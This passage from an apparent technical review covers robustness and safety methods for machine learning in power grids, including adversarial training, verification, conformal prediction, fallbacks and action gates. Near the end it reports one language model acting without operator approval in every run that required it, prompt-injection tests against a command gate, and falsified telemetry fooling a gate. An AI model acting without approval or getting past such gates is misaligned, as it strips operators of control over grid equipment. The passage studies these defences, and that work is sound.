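Efatinasab, Brighente and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids*, then built a defence called GAN-Stability. Real examples of instability are rare, so they trained it only on stable cases from the same simulated dataset (which their abstract calls "real-world"). In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to imitate real data. Here an added penalty,

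E[ max(0, m − ‖x − s‖) ],

pushes each generated case x away from stable cases s until the distance reaches m, set at four standard deviations. The discriminator learns to separate the stable cases from the generated ones and serves as the stability predictor. For the adversarial training, the software also alters stable cases slightly and labels them unstable. This departs from the standard method, which keeps the correct answer, and in effect trains the model to detect tampering.

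| Test | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cases labelled stable | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| Unstable cases labelled unstable | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Attacks with full knowledge of the model, labelled unstable | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| Attacks prepared on a substitute model, labelled unstable | 88.1% | 98.8% |
| GAN-GRID attacks, labelled unstable | 95.8% | 99.1% |

Adversarial training greatly improved the detection of unstable cases and slightly increased false alarms, to about one stable case in eleven. Overall accuracy was 98.1%, but about 95% of the test cases were unstable, so a model that always predicted "unstable" would have scored about 95% overall and 100% against every attack.

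The attack scores probably overstate the model's robustness. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the detection rate was 100% under three of the four attacks, higher than the 98.6% for unaltered unstable cases. A worst-case attack could not raise the detection rate, because an attacker who wants an unstable grid to look stable can always leave the data alone. Either the attacks failed to find the most damaging changes, or the score included altered stable cases, which an attacker trying to cause false alarms would want the model to label unstable.

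### Choosing a plan against the worst distribution

A planner who uses a scenario generator usually treats its distribution Q as correct and chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for errors in Q. It considers every distribution P in a set 𝒫 around Q and solves

min_x max_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[C(x, ξ)],

where C(x, ξ) is the cost of plan x in scenario ξ.

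Suppose plan A costs 100 under normal conditions and 1,000 in an extreme event, while plan B, which buys more reserve, costs 130 and 300. The generative model gives the event a probability of 2%. The expected cost is then 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 118 for plan A and 133.4 for plan B, so A is cheaper. If the set allows probabilities up to 10%, the worst-case expected costs are 190 for A and 147 for B, so the planner chooses B. The choice changes when the highest allowed probability passes 4.1%.

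The planner also has to decide how to measure the distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)],

is one common choice. Within a given KL distance, the worst distribution multiplies each scenario's probability by exp(C/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, with λ set so that the distance is used up. In the example, the planner switches to B at a distance of 0.0087, and a probability of 10% corresponds to a distance of 0.084. However, this multiplication cannot raise a probability of zero. If the generator never produces an ice storm, no KL set around it contains one, however large the set.

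The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability moves and how far. If demand in the extreme event is 10 GW above normal, a distance of 0.8 GW allows 8% of the probability to move from normal demand to the event, even if the generator gave the event zero probability. But the set of distributions within that distance can also include impossible scenarios, and the planner pays for protection against them. *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts its Wasserstein set to scenarios within known physical bounds.

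Zhou, Zhou and colleagues use the set to schedule generation and reserves a day ahead, with scenarios from variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models. They train each generator to lower the eventual cost of dispatch instead of maximising forecast accuracy, because too little reserve and too much reserve have different costs. Training this way reduced operating costs by 0.80% to 2.02%. The saving comes from the change in training, so it doesn't measure how much the robust optimisation contributes.

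*Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (Brenner and Amin, 2026) places a KL set around a generative model instead of around the historical record. The worst distribution can then give more weight to costly events that never occurred in the record, provided the model gives them nonzero probability. The optimiser can handle only a few scenarios, and a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing an event with a 2% probability. The algorithm therefore oversamples scenarios that are expensive under the current plan, corrects their weights, solves for a new plan and repeats.

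The method was tested on decisions about new capacity in a 20-zone network, including a test year unlike the training data. Compared with a KL-divergence set around the historical record, it lowered costs under distribution shift and had similar costs under familiar conditions. The advantage depended on a short record and a model that had learned enough structure to extrapolate, and it shrank as the record grew or conditions departed from that structure. The method therefore suits grids with only a few years of detailed data, but it helps least with the most unfamiliar events.

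### How large to make the set

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for combining generative models with such optimisation in *Assured Autonomy*, a conceptual paper without experiments. They observe that generative models produce likely outputs, whereas safe operation depends on rare failures and hard limits. They propose that a generative model supply scenarios, an optimiser choose actions that hold up under the worst nearby distribution, and a monitoring system switch to a conservative method when conditions leave the tested range. They prefer flow models because the same starting noise always produces the same scenario, so engineers can replay a failure, though they acknowledge that this repeatability doesn't make the output safe.

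Dai and colleagues argue that power grids already plan for the worst case because operators must prepare for the loss of major equipment. The comparison is only partly fair. The N-1 rule covers the loss of any one component, however unlikely, and anyone can check the list of components. With a set of distributions, someone must choose how large to make the set, which the paper calls "a calibration problem". It recommends basing the size on past periods of stress and reporting normal and worst-case results together.

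The historical record may be too short for this. For a single unknown probability, a common statistical rule for 95% confidence sets the KL distance at 3.84/(2n), where n is the number of independent observations. In the example, the planner would need about 220 observations before the set became small enough to favour plan A. If each observation is one winter, no utility has a long enough record. Planners also cannot tell from past periods of stress how much more severe a future storm will be.

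A very large set can also lead to a poor choice of plan. Suppose plan C costs 290 whatever happens. If the set allows any probability for the extreme event, C has the lowest worst-case cost (290, against 300 for B and 1,000 for A). But even if the event has a probability of 10%, C's expected cost is almost twice B's. The planner therefore has to judge which probabilities are credible, because the optimisation can only find the best plan for the set it is given.

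Dai and colleagues also write that, when data are scarce, how closely a generator matches the real process matters less than how well it can represent the set. Brenner and Amin's results suggest otherwise, at least for KL sets, because their method's advantage depended on what the model had learned about the process. It seems safer to add known rare events, such as a severe ice storm, to the scenarios by hand than to rely on a larger distance to produce them.

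### Proving limits on a network's output

Testing can find a bad input, as Parker's search did, but cannot show that none exists. Formal verification calculates limits that a network's output cannot exceed for any input in a given region.

Consider a tiny network that takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between −0.5 and 1. The true range is only 0 to 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x. If the safe limit is 0.8, the calculated upper bound of 1 is too high to prove the output safe, but the verifier can split the region and repeat the calculation on each part. The upper bound is then 0.5 for x from 0 to 0.5, and 0.75 both for x from 0.5 to 0.75 and for x from 0.75 to 1. All three bounds are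 below 0.8, so the output is safe everywhere in the region.

A widely used verifier, α,β-CROWN, works similarly but bounds the output with linear functions of the input, which preserve such dependence. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) gave the first formal guarantees for neural networks in power systems, using an exact optimisation method that becomes very slow for large networks. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) checked many line flows together on a graphics processor and reports a speed-up of more than 100 times over a standard commercial solver. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) bounded how much more a surrogate's answer could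 cost than the cheapest dispatch. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) used a verifier in choosing actions that keep a grid stable after a fault.

Among these works on AC optimal power flow, the largest verified neural networks cover grids of up to 793 buses. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, with three hidden layers of at most 250 neurons each, to predict the voltage at every bus. They also trained versions whose loss included the calculated bounds on the worst violations. The table gives violations in per unit, with arrows from ordinary training to training with bounds. The test results are for the networks trained with bounds.

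| Grid | Worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Proven limit on voltage violation | Proven limit on generator power violation | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 68.9 → 0.73 | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| 118-bus | 0.02 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 71.0 → 2.32 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| 300-bus | 0.08 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 172 → 17.2 | 5.9 → 8.0 |
| 793-bus | 0.05 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 19.9 → 28.3 |

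Giraud and colleagues describe all operating constraints as verified, but this means they calculated a limit on how large each violation could be, not that they proved there would be none. They did prove that no lines would be overloaded on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, they proved only that voltages would stay within 0.35 per unit of the permitted range, and a violation that large would be disastrous. The true worst case lies between this limit and the 0.05 found in tests. They capped the search for each limit at 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, so a longer search might narrow the gap.

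Training with bounds also reduced ordinary accuracy. On the 793-bus grid, the share of active load that the predicted voltages matched at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%, and the share of reactive load fell from 81.7% to 72.0%. The guarantees cover only loads between 60% and 100% of nominal with no lines out of service, so they don't apply in a heat wave that pushes loads above that range or after a line outage.

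Other work extends what verifiers can check. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) bounds how much a network's output can change in response to changes in its input, separately for different contingencies. The annual verification contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark for optimal power flow that checks power balance, line limits and generator limits. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) scales to a system with 8,316 buses, but it bounds the solution of an optimisation problem and doesn't involve a trained network.

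### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for a verifier, because it needs only their answers. The software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability p_A and the next one p_B, the answer cannot change for any alteration of the input smaller than

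R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and R measures the combined size of the changes across all inputs. In practice, the software estimates the probabilities from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

With probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 1.28σ. In the three-meter example, the intruder's two changes of 0.3 have a combined size of 0.42. Covering them would require a σ of at least 0.33, more than 16 times the meters' own noise. That much added noise would also hide many real events. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results suggesting that smoothing cannot avoid this trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

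Most noisy copies of a valid grid state violate physical limits. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding those copies and counting only the rest can make the guarantee false. If the software discards nine of every ten copies and 90% of the remainder have the same label, that label accounts for only 9% of all copies. In one of the paper's examples, the usual formula gives a safe distance of 0.19, but the label changes at 0.10.

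Their simplest remedy is to count the discarded copies in the total, which gives a valid but often smaller distance. Discarding is harmless if the permitted states form a convex set, which they do in the linear power-flow approximation but may not under the full AC equations. Khilji and colleagues also show that the usual formula remains valid if the software repairs each noisy copy, always by the same method, instead of discarding it. They tested image classifiers, and grid applications of smoothing seem rare.

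None of these works certifies a generative model used in a grid. The networks they verify give one answer for each input, but a generator's output also depends on random noise. A verifier could cover a limited range of that noise, but a diffusion model applies its network many times, and the verifier's bounds would tend to widen at each step. For a language model, developers would first have to define the set of allowed texts and a precise test for an unsafe answer.

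A generative model can, however, help certify another model. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a generator to represent realistic changes to an input, then applies smoothing to the generator's noise. The resulting guarantee covers the classifier that receives the generated inputs, and only for changes the generator can produce. If a similar generator for power grids were trained on a few mild winters, the guarantee would not cover a severe winter.

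## Measuring uncertainty and falling back to conventional methods

Without a formal guarantee, an operator needs another sign that a particular output may be wrong. Software can calculate a warning score for each output and use a conventional method instead if the score is too high. The danger is a silent failure, in which the score looks normal but the output is badly wrong.

### Warning signals

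| Signal | What it measures | When it fails silently |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among one model's samples | How much the model's own distribution leaves open | The distribution is wrong, for example because a biased meter has shifted every sample |
| Spread among separately trained models | How far the training data leave the answer undetermined | All the models have learned the same mistake |
| Distance from the training data | How unusual the input is | A familiar input now leads to a different outcome |
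| Reconstruction error | How badly a model trained on normal data reproduces the input | The model reproduces abnormal data well too |
| A language model's stated confidence | How sure the generated text claims to be | The model has read a false fact or learned an error |

To measure disagreement between models, developers usually train M copies of a network from different random starting points. If copy m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and μ is the average of the means, the combined variance is

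(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)².

The first term is the noise that the models predict in the data, and the second is the spread of their predictions. Suppose five copies predict loads of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 MW, each with a standard deviation of 30 MW. The combined standard deviation is 33 MW. If all five had predicted 1,000 MW, the second term would be zero, even if the true load were 1,200 MW.

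*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites several benchmarks in which such ensembles beat rival methods. However, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on neural substitutes for engineering simulations, warns that copies with highly correlated solutions show little spread even when their shared answer is wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) found this problem in graph neural networks, which many power-flow surrogates use. Across eight datasets, none from a power grid, the copies tended to make nearly the same predictions. On road-traffic speeds, an ensemble of five was more accurate than a constant guess but assigned worse probabilities. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

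*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) compares disagreement and distance as signals of unfamiliar conditions on a simulated 907-bus network. The model tested was a controller trained by trial and error to set the output of generators and batteries, not a generative model. Both signals worked well. With thresholds that caught 95% of unfamiliar episodes, each wrongly flagged about 6% to 8% of familiar ones.

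Disagreement between networks predicted the controller's loss of performance better than four distance and density scores did. Its rank correlation with that loss was 0.61, compared with between −0.16 and −0.22 for the four scores. This may be because the networks predicted the controller's future performance, whereas the distance scores reflected only how unusual the input was.

Reconstruction error doesn't reveal false readings that resemble normal ones, because a model trained on normal data can reproduce them accurately. This is probably why Razzaque and Hira's learned detector missed so many attacks on the full AC system.

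A confidence figure in a language model's answer, such as "90% sure", is generated text like the rest of the answer. A utility can check the figure by collecting past answers with the same figure and counting how many were right, but the result may not hold for new kinds of question. Asking the same question several times measures how consistent the answers are, not how accurate. For example, a model that is given a ticket with a false line rating will probably produce the same wrong answer each time.

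A model that answers questions can abstain when its answer is uncertain, as Fu and Gabriel's assistant does when a question fits none of its searches. Suppose a model would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and it declines 30, half of which it would have got wrong. It then answers 65 of the remaining 70 correctly, or 93%, but someone else has to answer the other 30. A forecasting model can't leave a gap, because operators need a forecast value to dispatch generation.

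### The size of a shift and the size of the error

An obvious way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data and raise an alarm when the two are far apart. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether this distance predicts forecasting error. They used road traffic data, so the result applies to grids only by analogy, but their two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, also forecast electricity load. They built nine distribution shifts from three datasets. The table gives the results for traffic flow in San Diego, with the distance in vehicles per 15 minutes.

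| Shift | Wasserstein distance | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55 | +29% | +8% |
| One group of sensors to another | 93 | −26% | −26% |
| Peak to off-peak hours | 142 | −34% | −35% |

The weekend shift was the smallest, yet it increased error the most. Across all nine shifts, the correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47, which could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20). The paper's title also overstates how harmless the large shifts were. Light off-peak traffic keeps absolute errors small, but relative to traffic volume, Chronos-2's off-peak error in San Diego rose by 63%. When Bishi and colleagues measured the models' accuracy against that of a simple historical average, the weekend shift still caused the largest loss of skill, and the correlation was close to zero, so distance was almost no help in predicting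 harm in either direction.

Part of the explanation is that these models rescale each input window by its own mean and standard deviation. For any a > 0 and any b, a forecaster f that works this way satisfies

f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b.

Suppose a data centre has added a steady 500 MW throughout the input window. The forecast also rises by 500 MW, so the error doesn't change, even though the distance between the old and new loads is 500 MW. A different daily pattern with the same range of loads could cause a large error while the distance stays close to zero.

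Based on earlier validation data, Bishi and colleagues kept Chronos-2 for weekdays and switched to the historical average at weekends. This cut the weekend error from 26.1 to 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, while adapting Chronos-2 to each new window raised it to 27.8. A utility could do the same for public holidays, but not for events such as ice storms, whose dates aren't fixed in advance.

### Split conformal prediction

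For scheduling reserves, an operator needs a range in megawatts more than a warning score. Split conformal prediction calculates such a range from a model's past errors, whatever kind of model it is:

1. Train the model on one block of data and freeze it.
2. Forecast m other cases, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses that the operator accepts.
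4. Subtract this error from each new forecast for the lower limit, and add it for the upper limit.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 100 MW, the 90th smallest is about 90 MW, so a forecast of 1,000 MW becomes a range of 910 to 1,090 MW.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the range will be wide. It no longer holds when conditions change. For example, if the errors become evenly spread from 0 to 200 MW, the same range of ±90 MW covers only 45% of outcomes.

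The calibration set also has to be large enough, since k can't exceed m. A 90% range needs at least 9 past errors and a 99% range at least 99. A utility that wants a separate 99% range for severe ice storms would need at least 99 past errors from such storms.

For a generative model, the software can start from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the samples, ℓ and u. For each calibration outcome y, it calculates a score, max(ℓ − y, y − u), which is positive if y fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. It then moves both limits outwards by the k-th smallest score, or inwards if that score is negative, to correct a range that has been too narrow or too wide.

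The calibration uses recorded outcomes, so any fault in the meter affects it. If the meter reads 5% low during both calibration and use, a 90% range will cover 90% of the faulty readings and perhaps far fewer of the true loads.

### Tests on load and prices

*Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) applied the method to the New York grid operator's day-ahead load forecasts, recalculating the ranges each day from about four years of past errors. From January 2014 to August 2026, the 90% ranges covered 89.5% of 111,010 hourly loads, with an average width of 1,017 MW. Even with daily recalculation, coverage in individual years varied from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019. The ranges therefore missed 16.7% of loads in 2016, two-thirds more than the intended 10%.

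Conformal calibration can still greatly improve on a forecasting program's own ranges. *pyconformal* (2026) reports that a standard program's default 90% ranges covered only 64.7% of outcomes on electricity data from Victoria, Australia. Split conformal prediction, recalibrated at every forecast, reached 90% coverage with wider ranges.

Forecast ranges with good average coverage can still fail in the most expensive hours. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) tested 90% ranges for British day-ahead prices in 2025.

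| Method | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, 52 hours above £200/MWh | Average width, £/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 89.5% | 12% | 32.5 |
| The same, with rolling conformal correction | 90.0% | 19% | 34.1 |
| Quantile regression forest | 91.7% | 71% | 36.6 |
| Combination of three models | 90.0% | 65% | 32.8 |

The conformal correction moves the limits by the same amount in every hour of the day, so it can't show when a spike is coming. The forest, a method based on decision trees, builds its ranges from past prices, so it retains earlier spikes. However, it can't predict a price above the highest in its training data. The combination also includes the recurrent network and a linear model.

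Even a perfect 90% range would miss more than 10% of these 52 hours, because they were selected for having turned out expensive. But this applies to every method in the table, and the gap between 12% and 71% is too wide for the selection to explain.

### Ranges that adapt

If conditions change, the software can give more weight to recent errors or to errors from similar conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes weights of p_new(x)/p_old(x), which compare how common an input x is now with how common it was in the calibration data. These weights work for a hotter summer only if households respond to heat as before and the calibration data include hot days.

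Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. It uses a working miss rate αₜ and updates it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.9γ, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.1γ. Adding up T updates gives

share of misses − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

Since αₜ can't go far outside 0 to 1, the difference shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever happens to the data. But with γ = 0.001 and α₁ = 0.1, it takes about 9,000 hours, or just over a year, to guarantee a miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target. With γ = 0.05 it takes 190 hours, but the ranges fluctuate more.

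*Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) tested the method on nine series of wind, solar and hydro output. Overall coverage was 88% to 91%, but on average only 61% of windows of 24 readings met the 90% target. A window meets the target if it has at most two misses, so even if misses occurred independently 10% of the time, only 56% of windows would meet it. The average shortfall, which is more informative, was about 4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for independent misses, so the misses clustered somewhat.

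Their own version reacts more strongly to clustered misses and met the target in about 73% of windows. Its ranges were 4% to 57% wider and covered 90% to 94% of outcomes overall, so the extra width probably accounts for much of the improvement.

The working miss rate can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note in *conformalForecast* that the method may then produce an unbounded or empty range. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) reports an infinite average width for one adaptive method on electricity demand in New South Wales. An infinite range always contains the actual value, so a utility that monitors only coverage would count it as a success. Treating such a range as an abstention would be safer.

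### False alarms

Consider a detector that catches 99% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If it checks every five minutes, or 288 times a day, it will raise about three false alarms a day. If one interval in 10,000 is truly bad, a bad one occurs about every 35 days, after roughly 100 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.0001 × 0.99)/(0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%.

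Catching every bad output would barely change this figure. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. Requiring two alarms in a row would achieve that rate if false alarms were independent, but it would delay each alarm by five minutes. However, unusual weather that triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next.

Thresholds that look strict in research can cause far too many false alarms when used to trigger a fallback. *Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models* (2025), which doesn't use grid data, switches to a physics-informed model when the prediction error exceeds a 90% conformal threshold. If the error were checked every five minutes, this threshold would produce about 29 false alarms a day.

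Automatic switching to a conventional method can tolerate more false alarms than a person can. With 100 false alarms for each real one, switching is worthwhile if using a bad output does more than about 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary switch. That may be true where the conventional forecast is nearly as good as the AI forecast. An operator who has to investigate every alarm from the same detector may soon start to ignore it.

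### Handover and return

The fallback depends on what the model does. A regression or last week's load can replace a forecast, and a power-flow solver can replace a surrogate model. If the model reconstructs a reading, the software can mark that reading as missing instead.

Zhang sets the threshold using harmful cases, meaning held-out cases in which the AI controller did much worse than a reference controller. The procedure calculates the disagreement score for each case and places the threshold so that 90% of the scores lie above it. In tests, a conventional optimiser then took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from violated limits in the critical cases. With a threshold that only 80% of the harmful cases exceed, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of that cost. Most of the safety gain came from handing control to the optimiser in the majority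 of episodes.

Another kind of trigger is based on predicted consequences. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes software that calculates which states a system could reach in the near future and hands control to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This can catch a dangerous action in familiar conditions, but only if the calculation starts from the system's true state.

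A single threshold, as in Zhang's rule, can cause rapid switching between methods when the score fluctuates around it. If the AI forecast is 1,000 MW and the conventional one is 1,080 MW, each switch moves the schedule by 80 MW. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds and a waiting time. For example, the software might switch to the conventional method when the score exceeds 1.0 and return to the AI only after the score has stayed below 0.7 for an hour. It can also phase in the new schedule over several intervals, unless the old one is unsafe.

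During the fallback, the AI model can keep running in the background without affecting the grid. Staff can compare its forecasts with what happened to help decide whether to use it again. After a suspected attack, they need to find the cause before restoring the model, even if the warning score is low, because the intruder may have changed the inputs to lower the score.

### When the fallback fails too

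A conventional method that uses the same faulty data as the AI can make the same mistake. Suppose a substation meter sticks at 900 MW while the load rises to 1,000 MW. An AI forecast and a regression based on the latest reading may both come out near 900 MW, and their agreement will look reassuring. In Windmann and colleagues' benchmark, even the method that repeats past values lost accuracy with faulty sensors. Zhang's optimiser works from the same state as the AI controller, so after a false data injection it would find the best dispatch for the falsified state rather than the grid's actual state.

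The right fallback therefore depends on the cause. A forecast from the calendar and last year's records doesn't need today's meter readings, so it is useful when the meter has failed but poor in a record heat wave. In the heat wave, a method that uses current readings is better. If the cause is unknown, the operator can run both methods and hold enough reserve for the higher forecast.

Speed also limits the fallback to conventional methods. Suppose a surrogate screens 5,000 outage cases in 5 seconds and a solver needs half a second for each. If the detector rejects every case, one processor will take about 42 minutes, but results are due every five minutes. The utility would need at least nine processors working in parallel, most of them idle on ordinary days. An intruder could also exploit this by sending unusual readings that trigger the detector and force the utility to use the slower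 method.

Conventional solvers sometimes fail too, as the solver repair in *ML-OPF-Bench* did. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) also reports cases that didn't converge, and traces some invalid results to a beta version of a GPU library. The fallback therefore needs a time limit and a second fallback, such as the last schedule that passed all checks. That schedule is safe only while the grid still resembles the one on which the schedule passed, so after a line opens, the operator may have to reduce flows by hand before any calculation finishes.

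## Checking each action before it reaches equipment

A warning score shows how doubtful an output is, but not what would happen if someone acted on it. A utility that lets an AI agent act therefore needs an action gate, a check outside the AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action.

### Untrusted proposers and trusted gates

The idea comes from older work on safety-critical control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system. A monitor switches control between this controller and a simple, safe backup.

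In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast one if other software stops it from adding or deleting items, checks that the result is in order, and runs the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The result is always correct, and the arrangement saves time because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

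Commands to a physical system often have no such test of correctness, so the monitor applies a weaker test and rejects any command that might make the system unstable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a simpler backup based on control laws from the Boeing 747, by then more than 25 years old. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

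A safety shield does a similar job for software that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces the learner's choice only if it is unsafe. Both must also rule out states from which danger can no longer be avoided, such as a car moving too fast to stop before a cliff.

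*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a shield that simulates each proposed grid action and permits it if no line would exceed its rating. Otherwise, the shield searches a small set of prepared actions for a safe one that changes as few controls as possible.

Some gates for language models check permission instead of physical effect. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* reports tests of such a gate on a model of the Greek transmission network. The gate runs only listed tools, limits the number of steps, and holds any action with side effects until an operator approves that exact action. It also fills in every number in an answer from the calculation results. These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. Without the gate, one of the models acted without approval in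 all 45 runs that required it.

In those tests, software acted as the operator and approved the proposals, so the tests don't show whether a person would notice a dangerous one. In a separate set of runs, the model three times submitted a proposal for approval to act on one line when the request had named two, and none of these proposals broke a rule.

### TwinGridShield's test of consequences

*TwinGridShield* presents a gate that checks what an action would do to the grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so every command has to pass through the following steps:

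1. The software accepts only four typed commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a share of the load at a bus, or do nothing.
2. A network twin takes the current state of the grid and calculates the linear power flow that would follow the command.
3. The software checks whether the predicted state lies in a safe set. The grid must stay connected, lines and generators must stay within their limits, and the disconnected load must stay within fixed budgets.
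4. If the command passes, the software releases it. Otherwise nothing happens to the grid, and an operator or a separately certified controller receives a list of the violated limits.

If x is the current state, a the command, f(x, a) the predicted state and S the safe set, the gate releases a well-formed command only when

f(x, a) ∈ S.

The rule doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the command, so a prompt injection can't get past it by clever wording. In a test on a 14-bus grid, 421 of the 500 commands proposed under simulated attack were unsafe. A format check let through all 421, a text filter let through 210, and TwinGridShield let through none. TwinGridShield also blocked no safe commands and usually took less than half a millisecond.

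In this test, a random process proposed the commands instead of a language model. The author set it to choose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% under attack, so the figure doesn't measure how easily an attacker could mislead a real agent.

Another limitation is that the same linear model both labelled the commands as safe or unsafe and decided whether to release them, so the zero shows only that the software applies its own rule correctly. In a more informative second experiment, the gate kept its original model while the actual loads or line ratings differed from it. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

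| Error in the gate's data | No error | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each load too high or too low, by up to the stated amount | 0% | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every actual line rating below the recorded one, by the stated amount | 0% | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out, while overstated ratings all make the grid look safer than it is. If a line is recorded as carrying 100 MW but can carry only 80 MW, the gate will approve an action that puts 90 MW on it. A utility could make the gate use 80% of every recorded rating. In this experiment, that would have prevented every unsafe release caused by overstated ratings. But where the records were correct, the gate would then refuse any action that loaded a line to between 80% and 100% of its rating.

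The exact percentages may not carry over to real grids. The standard 14-bus case has no suitable line ratings, so the author set each one at 1.35 times the line's normal flow, or 25 MW if that was higher.

### When the agent and the gate share false data

Wrong ratings are one case of a more general weakness, which is that an agent and its gate usually rely on the same state estimate and network records. If those are wrong, the gate will tend to approve the agent's mistake, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the action is safe. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) calls this shared-evidence failure.

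Xia studies local feeders with many solar units. Power from these units raises the voltage, so at midday the operator may cap their output to keep the voltage below 1.05 times nominal. An agent then asks to raise some of the caps. Suppose an intruder has falsified the solar units' telemetry, so that the estimated voltage at one bus is 1.041 when the actual voltage is 1.047. The network twin predicts that the request will raise the voltage at that bus by 0.006.

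| Source of the present voltage | Present voltage | Predicted rise | Predicted voltage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified state estimate | 1.041 | 0.006 | 1.047 | Approve |
| Independent smart meter | 1.047 | 0.006 | 1.053 | Refuse |

The bad-data test helps little here because a local feeder has few other instruments for checking a solar unit's telemetry. On Xia's simulated feeder, typically only about 1% of a change in a unit's reported active power appeared in its residual. The telemetry also often passes through equipment vendors' cloud services. Xia cites a 2025 report in which the security firm Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in three major vendors' products and cloud platforms.

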